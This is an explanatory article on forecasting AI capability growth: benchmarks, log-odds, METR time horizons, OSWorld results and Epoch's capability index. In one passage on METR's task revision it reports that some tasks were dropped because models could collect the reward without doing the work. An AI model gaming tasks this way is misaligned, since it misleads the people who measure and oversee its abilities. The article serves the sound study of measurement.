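# Forecasting which capabilities of neural networks will improve fastest

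## What it means for one capability area to improve faster than another

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, and so are many of the systems that recognise images or steer robots. Their abilities have grown quickly but unevenly, with faster progress in mathematics and programming than in handling physical objects. Capability forecasting tries to predict which abilities will improve next. Forecasters first need to define "fastest", because the word has several meanings that can rank the same two abilities in opposite order.

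### Training, benchmarks and generalisation

A neural network has a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Each training step compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. The first and broadest stage for a language model is pretraining, in which the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the text that comes next.

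*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates the procedure on the 15 puzzle, a sliding game with fifteen numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid. Bhatia writes each solved game as a sentence made up of sixteen symbols for the starting position, one symbol for each tile that moves, and a full stop. A network that learns to continue these sentences plays the game correctly just by predicting text correctly.

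In reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. Rewards are reliable and easy to compute when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, links the large gains in those fields to such rewards.

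Researchers measure what a model has learned with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the things people infer from a picture at a glance. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions about photographs and video clips, and three rounds of review cut these to 522. An answer counts only if it meets every point on a marking list. People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, with a margin of error of about four points. Its score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so lucky guessing explains little of the result. One question, reproduced in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), shows a row of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit on the shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6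 Astra answered no on all three attempts.

Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on cases outside its training data. A fresh scramble of the 15 puzzle is an in-distribution test for Bhatia's network because it comes from the same pool as the training games. A five-by-five board would be out-of-distribution because it differs in kind from those games. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, orders new cases by their distance from the training data: new samples, new populations, new domains (cartoons in place of photographs, Icelandic in place of English), new tasks and new types of data. Rohlfs expects performance to fall at each step, and even new samples reduce it. Comparing popular image classifiers on a separately compiled test set, Rohlfs found suggestive evidence that overfitting, the learning of accidental patterns in the training data, accounted for errors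 on 20% or more of test cases. That share stayed roughly stable while training performance improved.

The boundary is harder to draw for large language models. Their training text covers much of what people have written, and outsiders can rarely inspect it, so a task that looks novel to its designer may closely resemble examples in the data.

### Capability areas and jaggedness

A capability area is a group of tasks that draw on similar skills and that researchers measure together, such as competition mathematics or computer use. Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities compared with a person's. Karpathy coined the related phrase "jagged intelligence". In 2024 he contrasted language models with human brains, saying that in humans, knowledge and problem-solving are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood (quoted in The Indian Express, *How 'jagged intelligence'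 can reframe the AI debate*).

In a November 2026 test, for example, language models controlled a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model got five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. A person who can work an abacus can generally load a washing machine, but Astra did very well on the abacus and toy piano tasks and failed at the laundry. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that neither it nor any of its eight rivals got a single item into the machine.

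The laundry example also shows that how fast an area improves depends on which tasks the test's designers included, since "robot control" here covers both tasks at the ceiling and tasks at zero. Dividing areas more finely only partly solves this problem. Guo and colleagues split their benchmark into four parts and found that the social questions were the hardest, with an average score of 24.4% against 34.1% for the rest. Performance still varies below that level. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes high competence on some tasks and high error on others that look alike, where a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

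The gaps in what models can do also change over time. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, contrasted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the reading of analog clocks, which the top model managed only about half the time. By September 2026 the best clock score was 66.7%, up from 13.3% a year earlier, according to Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the remaining gaps in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are in taste and judgement. When asked to recreate a famously hard literature course, the model first produced a version that was accurate but joyless, and did not notice the problem. This is one experienced user's assessment of work at a computer, and Fable 5.2 was also among the nine models that failed with the laundry.

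### Four units of speed

The simplest unit for measuring improvement is the percentage point. Suppose the score in one area rises from 5% to 20% in a year, and the score in another rises from 50% to 80%. The second area gained 30 points and the first gained 15, so the second seems to have improved twice as fast.

Log-odds give the opposite ranking. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When the first area improved from 5% to 20%, its odds of success rose from 1/19 to 1/4, a factor of 4.75, and its log-odds rose from −2.94 to −1.39, a gain of 1.56. When the second area improved from 50% to 80%, its odds rose from 1 to 4, a factor of 4, and its log-odds rose from 0 to 1.39, a gain of 1.39.

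Neither ranking is a mistake. Log-odds suit a picture in which success follows an S-shaped curve in some underlying skill:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

Here *θ* is the model's skill, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. Equal steps of skill add equal amounts of log-odds, but the number of points they add depends on the starting score. A step of 0.1 in log-odds adds about 2.5 points at a score of 50% and half a point at 5%. A ranking by points therefore favours areas with scores near 50%, regardless of how fast skill is growing. Points are still the right unit for predicting how many more tasks a model will complete this year.

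Log-odds fail at both ends of the scale. A score of zero, such as the one for laundry, has no finite log-odds. Near the top, a rise from 98% to 99% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 67%, but the extra point may be noise. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% in widely used benchmarks.

Real cases can be harder to separate than the invented pair, and the table adds three. The furniture figures come from a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which models compare photographs of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture with the instructions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026).

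| Area | Earlier best | Later best | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented area A | 5% | 20% | 15 | 1.56 |
| Invented area B | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| Computer use (OSWorld; Stanford HAI) | 12% | 66.3% | 54 | 2.67 |
| Analog clocks (ClockBench; Illingworth) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 53 | 2.57 |
| Furniture errors (IT之家) | 28% | 80% | 52 | 2.33 |

Clock reading gained slightly more than furniture checking in both units. But it did so over a year, compared with about ten months for furniture checking, so furniture checking gained more per month in both units. The furniture test had only 60 photographs, and its top score is uncertain by up to ten points, so the two are best treated as tied.

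A third unit, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Progress is expressed as a doubling time, so moving from ten minutes to twenty counts the same as moving from five hours to ten. Unlike a success rate, the time horizon has no ceiling at 100%. It requires an area where tasks range widely in length and longer tasks are harder. Software fits that description fairly well, but clock reading does not, because a person can read any clock in seconds. The robot's chores do not fit either, because loading a washing machine takes a person little time but was beyond every model.

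The fourth unit is the time from a benchmark's launch to its saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark has been shown to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler threshold of 80% accuracy. By that rule, models had passed 27 benchmarks, including nearly all of those released before 2025, and had yet to pass 25. The furniture test would now count as passed too, but under the stricter definition it would not count as saturated without evidence that 80% is close to its ceiling.

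Under any definition, a benchmark's launch date is a poor point from which to measure improvement. At launch, the best model scored 13.3% on the clock benchmark and 53.6% on the visual inference benchmark. If both areas then progressed at the same pace, the visual inference benchmark would saturate sooner, and the difference would reflect how hard the designers made their questions.

Descriptions of progress in a single area can differ greatly depending on the unit used. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, rates them by their odds of outscoring one another. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the leader's odds against π0, the best system in the index in October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years and about every five weeks from September 2026, reaching roughly 100 to 1. The share of tasks that the best system completes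 at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% over the last three months, on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the top language model completes one in ten. A system can have odds of 100 to 1 against an older system and still fail nine hard tasks in ten, because the odds measure only how likely it is to score higher than the older system.

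Playground also claims that robot skill is now improving faster than coding skill. The two have no common unit, so the company fitted a line through 13 earlier language models, relating their robot ratings to their average percentiles on coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra lies 382 rating points above the line. This is good evidence that the model controls robots better than its coding scores would suggest. It is weaker evidence that robot skill is improving faster, because the coding percentile cannot exceed 100 and was already 79 for the previous Astra.

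### Three different forecasts

People who argue about what AI will do next are often making different predictions.

One question is how well an existing model will do on a task nobody has tried it on. This is about generalisation, not change over time. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* finds that models often do worse on a new, harder benchmark even in a domain where they had been doing well, so high scores on older tests are an unsafe guide.

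Another kind of forecast predicts how the next model will score on a task that researchers already measure. Forecasters base it on past scores, which can mislead them. On the visual benchmark of Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, a difference well inside the margin of error. A forecaster with those two scores would have predicted a score in the low thirties for the next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, but it scored 46.6%.

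The third question is which areas will reach a human standard first. The answer depends as much on the distance left to cover and the choice of standard as on speed. In the table, the scores for computer use and clock reading rose by almost the same amount to almost the same level. But people do less well on the computer tasks than on the clocks, so the computer-use score was within 6 points of human performance, while the clock score was still 22 points short of the 89.1% that people managed. The remaining gaps are about 0.3 and 1.4 in log-odds, so at equal speed computer use would reach human performance long before clock reading.

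A method can work well for one of these forecasts and be useless for another. A map of where today's models generalise badly is directly relevant to the first. It may or may not help with the other two, because a weak spot could reflect a lasting difficulty or just something developers have not yet worked on. Clock reading was an obvious weakness in September 2025, and the score then rose fivefold in a year. One case can't settle whether the map helps with those forecasts, but it shows that models don't always stay weak where they are weak now.

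### Why the order matters

Economists want to know the order in which capabilities will improve because it may indicate which jobs AI will affect next. The order matters more to safety researchers because some abilities, such as deceiving people, breaking into computers or acquiring resources, are hazardous in themselves. Long-range planning expands what a system can do with all its other skills, though it is not hazardous in itself. The more suddenly such an ability arrives, the more developers and governments need to have prepared in advance, so it is worth looking for precursors, the lesser skills that tend to appear first.

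The order in which abilities improve may also matter. If AI systems become good at safety research well before they can do serious harm, people could use the earlier systems to work out how to control the later ones. If the dangerous abilities come first, that help would arrive too late. Researchers have not settled which order is more likely. One difficulty is that useful and dangerous abilities may not be separate areas, and if the same skill serves both purposes, neither can come first. Karpathy's example of recent progress, as quoted by The Decoder, was an OpenAI coding model that can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, "or find and exploit vulnerabilities in computer systems."

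## Extrapolating the trend of each area

The simplest way to forecast an area is to plot its past scores against time and extend the line. The time horizon suits this better than percentage scores because it has no ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a measure of progress. The paper came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and METR's measurements have become the most widely used trend line in capability forecasting.

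### From success rates to a time horizon

The method starts with people. Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with lengths from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. Each model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that links its chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

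ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* · log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is the slope. When the task length equals *h*, the logarithm on the right is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *β*. This is the S-curve from the previous section, with the logarithm of human time used as the task's difficulty.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on these tasks. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks and 77% of fifteen-minute tasks. For an 80% success rate, tasks must be about five times shorter than the model's horizon, which agrees with the factor of 4 to 6 that Kwa and colleagues measured. For 99%, the formula gives a factor of about 200, but nobody can check it. One of the paper's main authors estimates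 in a METR note on its limitations (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of length.

The final step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The estimates for single models are much less certain than this doubling time, but their errors tend to go in the same direction, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimated horizon. The slope is therefore more reliable than any single model's estimate.

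A one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a capable newcomer, not how long a model can work alone. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real repairs to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers, and the models' results matched the contractors' times.

The formula also converts a trend in log-odds into a doubling time, since the yearly gain in log-odds divided by *β* is the number of doublings per year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) tracked the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. The fitted odds of success grew 5.8-fold a year, a gain of 1.76 in log-odds. With a *β* of 0.6, that is about 2.9 doublings a year, or one every four months. However, the scores mix developers' own figures with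 independent ones, and the *β* comes from METR's tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their full method to the same benchmark for late 2023 and 2024, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspect that the benchmark's time labels understate how long the easier bugs take someone unfamiliar with the code.

### Recovering a horizon from a single score

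Most benchmarks have only one published percentage per model, which is not enough to fit both the horizon *h* and the slope *β*. For these benchmarks, METR assumes a slope of 0.6 and uses the known or estimated human times for all the tasks to find the horizon at which the average predicted success equals the published score. Only one horizon fits, because the predicted score always rises with the horizon.

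Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. The usual form is *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *q*, where *q* is the chance of success from the formula above and *c* is the chance of guessing right. With four options, a model should score 62.5% on tasks as long as its horizon. METR sets *c* to one over the number of options for multiple-choice tests, to zero for free answers, and to 1/1000 for the AIME mathematics contest, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

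The estimated horizon can depend heavily on the assumed slope. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 2-, 8- and 32-minute tasks, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 8 minutes at any slope. If the model scores 90%, its horizon is 153 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and 58 minutes with a slope of 1.2. Both horizons are beyond the longest task, so they are determined mostly by the assumed slope.

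METR ran into this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles with a true slope well above 0.6. The shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of one model with a high overall score, and it made progress look faster than it was. Its estimates were better on METR's own tasks, usually within 25% of the full method's.

### How far apart the areas were in 2025

With these tools METR compared nine existing benchmarks, adding road data for Tesla's driver-assistance system.

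| Area | Frontier horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The computer-use row is based on OSWorld, in which a model operates a desktop from screenshots, and WebArena, in which it uses websites. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so the slope for that benchmark is an assumption.

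For driving, METR took the average distance between the times drivers had to take over, converted it to time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied by ln 2. The factor of ln 2 comes from assuming a constant failure rate. If takeovers come every *k* minutes on average, the chance of lasting *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*), which falls to one half when *t* = *k* ln 2. The data come from volunteers, who might use the system only where they trust it. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow trend describes Tesla's product better than self-driving as a whole.

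The method does not work for video, where success depends little on length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR found that if this decline continued, the score would drop below half only beyond 1,000 minutes, which is not a useful estimate. It then tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, using a benchmark that marks which parts of a video each question needs, but success still barely changed. A question about a film may need only two or three moments from it however long the film is, whereas a longer programming job usually has more steps that can go wrong. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's fee also did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, and METR could not explain why. METR drops a benchmark from the analysis when more than half of the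 models have a slope below 0.25.

### The lag forecast, and what happened to computer use

If two areas have the same doubling time *d*, and one has a horizon *k* times shorter, it trails the other by *d* · log₂(*k*). An area with a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, which is about 23 months if each doubling takes four months. Over the table's range of two to six months per doubling, the lag is 11 to 34 months.

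The starting level matters a lot in a forecast of a year or two, but the growth rate matters more in longer forecasts. If the trailing area's horizon doubled only every 20 months, it would need more than nine years to reach the leader's current level. After one year, the leader's horizon would have grown eightfold and the trailing area's by half, widening the gap from 50-fold to about 260-fold.

Computer use was the only area in METR's study with a short horizon, and METR said it could not tell whether such areas would catch up or stagnate. The later scores are a fair test of this, although they come from two benchmarks of very different length.

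Scores on the original OSWorld are close to the ceiling. On its revised version, OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% on 1 August 2026, and the best agent of any kind reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's copy of the official table, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). OSWorld's tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced them with 108 workflows that take about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an outdated portal, matches receipts to bank records, finds an employee number in an old report, and has to notice an email that arrives midway and changes the task.

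Agents that had completed 79% to 83% of the old tasks completed between 13% and 21% of the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, and the best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%. The time-horizon formula predicts a drop of about this size. With a slope of 0.6, a score of 80% falls to 12% when tasks become 48 times longer. Task length alone therefore accounts for most of the drop on average. It predicts results on individual tasks less well, since the benchmark's developers found that jobs people consider easy often stay hard for agents.

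OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores, and it is easy to mix them up. Graders check each task at about 27 points on average and give it a score *s* between 0 and 1. As *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them out for *N* tasks, they are:

partial score = 100 · (sum of all *s*) / *N*

full completion = 100 · (number of tasks with *s* = 1) / *N*

The horizon model requires each task to be recorded as a success or a failure, so only the full-completion score fits it. The partial score is far higher. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% on it while completing 13.0% of tasks. A chart that used full completion for one model and the partial score for its successor would show a large improvement that didn't occur.

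The next table compares METR's forecast with the results. The forecast starts from a computer-use horizon of 2 minutes in March 2025, which is 100 minutes divided by 50, and doubles it every four months. The implied horizon is a crude estimate from the full-completion rate, assuming a slope of 0.6 and that every task has the median length. The table lists each model's release month, except for Opus 4.8, where it lists the month of testing. The newer scores come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and a tracker by the company Steel. Snorkel AI is a partner in the benchmark, and Steel collects scores that developers report for their own models.

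| Model | Month (2026) | Source | Full | Partial | Implied horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | *OSWorld 2.0* | 13.0% | 49.5% | 11 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% | 20 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | July | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 39 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | July | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% | 74 min | 32 min |
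| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | Steel | 41.7% | 77.9% | 65 min | 45 min |

The forecast held up well, with every implied horizon within a factor of about 2.3 of it. METR had worried about missing a sudden catch-up or a stall in computer use, but neither happened. Computer use continued roughly on its own trend, about two years behind software.

The results in the table are too inconsistent to support a finer conclusion than that. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, 13 points apart, without explaining why. Steel notes that Anthropic changed tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run, that the benchmark's August release differs from its June one, and that OpenAI reports only on the 82 tasks that run offline. Spending also differs between models. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task in its best configuration, roughly twice as much as Opus 4.7, and its full-completion score was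 2.4 points higher. Any of these differences could explain the apparent speed-up between April and September. The current gap to software is also unknown, because software horizons are now longer than the tests can measure.

In this case, the trend also predicted progress better than the 2025 diagnosis of agents' weaknesses, though that diagnosis was correct at the time. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, and METR attributed the short horizon partly to poor perception. A forecaster in early 2025 might reasonably have expected little progress in computer use until perception improved. By June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* found that basic control of the screen was no longer the problem. Agents instead dropped stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing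 their own mistakes.

### Where researchers have documented a speed-up

A constant doubling time is an assumption, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested on four measures of progress: METR's time horizons, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems), and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

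Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and measured how well each predicted the following six months. It then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the test. This method favors curves that forecast well, rather than those that fit all the data closely only because they are flexible.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines fit this pattern best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the data do not determine the growth rate.

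WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Applying their faster rate to an area such as social judgement would be a guess.

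In the areas that improve fastest, benchmark scores soon get too close to 100% for their trend to be extrapolated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified is 97%.

### Where the line breaks

METR's own suite has the same problem. In January 2026 METR enlarged it to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the enlarged suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to produce. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* recalls that several researcher-years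 went into an incomplete set of human timings, and expects the cost to grow exponentially with task length. People have timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and errors in the estimates for the other 26 would distort the recent trend.

Rerunning largely the same models on the enlarged set of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. In a two-year forecast, using 131 days instead of 165 makes the predicted horizon 2.2 times as long. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks' slightly different spread of difficulty.

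Faulty tasks also distort the slope. In the same revision, METR removed 15 tasks and altered 53, in some cases because descriptions confused people, scoring contained errors, or models could get the reward without doing the work. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and success on the valid tasks rises from 90% to 98%, the published score rises from 85.5% to 93.1%. That is a gain of 0.83 in log-odds, about half the 1.69 gained on those valid tasks, so progress in the area seems to slow as it approaches mastery. Exploitable tasks make progress look faster, because a model that learns the trick appears to have gained a skill.

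A survey of benchmarks also overstates how quickly abilities improve in general, because areas where nobody expects progress seldom get a benchmark. Designers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, as METR admits of its own work. METR names this as a possible bias in its nine-benchmark comparison, and points out that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that none of the nine benchmarks measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, calling the software tasks contrived and the human testers a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

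Unrealistic benchmarks may overstate models' ability more than their rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but they improved on messy and tidy tasks at a similar rate. However, all of these tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison does not cover the messiest work, where no program can judge the result.

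### Horizons without a stopwatch

If timing people on tasks is the bottleneck, the models' own results might replace it. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) collected models' successes and failures across several benchmarks and estimated each model's skill and each task's difficulty together. They then used METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time. The logarithm of human time rose almost linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much time.

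They then estimated how long humans would take on tasks outside METR's set. For Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, 92% of the estimates fell between half and double the recorded time of the first human team to finish. The method could use only challenges that at least one model had solved. The resulting frontier horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run rate. The two results are not fully independent, because METR's tasks set the scale and form part of the data.

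BRIDGE has a more basic limit as a tool for comparing areas. It estimates how long a task takes people from how hard the task is for models, assuming the two are related as they are in software. In early 2025, a model that handled software jobs of an hour and a half could fail at a two-minute desktop task. BRIDGE would have estimated that the desktop task takes a person hours, which would have hidden the fifty-fold lag. It can extend a trend within an area where its calibration holds, but finding an area's lag still requires timing people on the tasks.

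### Does the curve draw its own line?

A more radical objection is that the steady exponential is an artefact of the method. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the frontier moved through horizons of one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The post also reproduced METR's trend from overall accuracy alone, using an S-curve with the same slope for every model. On this view, fitting an S-curve makes almost any steady gain in accuracy look like exponential growth.

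A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give similar results, and showed a cruder one that did. Another commenter used no curve, estimating success at each task length only from tasks of similar length and noting the lengths at which it could be 50%. This increased the uncertainty but left the overall trend about the same. The post's author accepted that the S-curve probably does not matter much, but still objected that the tasks are few and match what developers train for.

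The METR employee explains the straight line by noting that task lengths in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. Together, these make the horizon grow exponentially. Unlike the rise in scores, the spread of lengths is partly the designers' choice, and it affects comparisons between areas. With a slope of 0.6, ten extra points near the middle of the scale correspond to about 1.4 doublings on a suite whose lengths span a factor of 10,000, as METR's do, but only 0.8 on one that spans a factor of 20. Two areas whose scores rise equally fast can have quite different doubling times solely because their suites span different ranges of lengths.

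Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and o3 about 66%, which METR's method converts into a threefold difference in time horizon. Another commenter found this hard to believe, doubting that a person who scored 75% would be three times as good an engineer as one who scored 65%, but the method doesn't imply that. A horizon three times as long means that the model can succeed at longer tasks, and METR says that doubling the horizon does not double how much work can be automated.

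Even if we accept the tasks and the S-curve, the shape of future growth is uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted METR's results with a model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Four growth shapes fit the past data equally well but gave different forecasts. Steady exponential growth reaches a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a gently accelerating curve reaches it between mid-2028 and early 2032. METR's 80% horizons are also about ten times too high, according to the same analysis. METR defends the exponential because it fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic trend. That rules out those two extremes, but it does not rule out mildly accelerating curves.

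## How far different areas improve together

Forecasters who draw a separate trend line for each area treat the areas as unrelated. If a single underlying ability drives all of them, forecasters can do better by pooling every benchmark into one trend and working out each area's scores from it. Epoch AI assumes there is such an ability in the ECI, its single score for each model.

### One capability per model

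Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and an S-curve links them:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small rise in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. This is the S-curve from the earlier sections with the added restriction that a model has the same capability in every area.

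The table shows what happens to three invented benchmarks when capability rises from 0 to 1.

| Difficulty | Slope | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 50% | 38 | 2 |

Underlying progress is the same in all three rows, but on a chart of the scores, the third area would appear to improve five times as fast as the second. Converting the scores to log-odds removes the effect of difficulty but not the effect of slope.

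Under the one-factor model, the areas that seem to improve fastest will be those whose benchmarks have steep slopes and scores near 50%. If frontier capability grows by *g* a year, a benchmark with slope *α* gains *αg* in log-odds a year, and its score *p* grows at a rate of about *αg* · *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster needs two constants for each benchmark and one shared trend, instead of a trend for each area.

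Scores can also differ widely within an area. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues fitted the statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing every slope by it. To get a single solution, they gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

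### How well the common trend predicted

The fit is good for such a simple model, which accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between neural networks on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. However, the networks range from weak old ones to strong new ones, which almost any measure of ability would rank roughly correctly.

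Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, so on this trend the best model would score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 3.2 about a year after GPT-5.

A backtest of the method projected the trend in general capability forward from the start of September 2024 and compared it with actual progress over the following year. The projection was slightly too low because reasoning models then took over the frontier. The date was chosen as close to the worst possible one, so a small error is a respectable result. But the backtest did not check whether the model predicts which benchmarks will rise fastest, which a forecast of separate areas needs.

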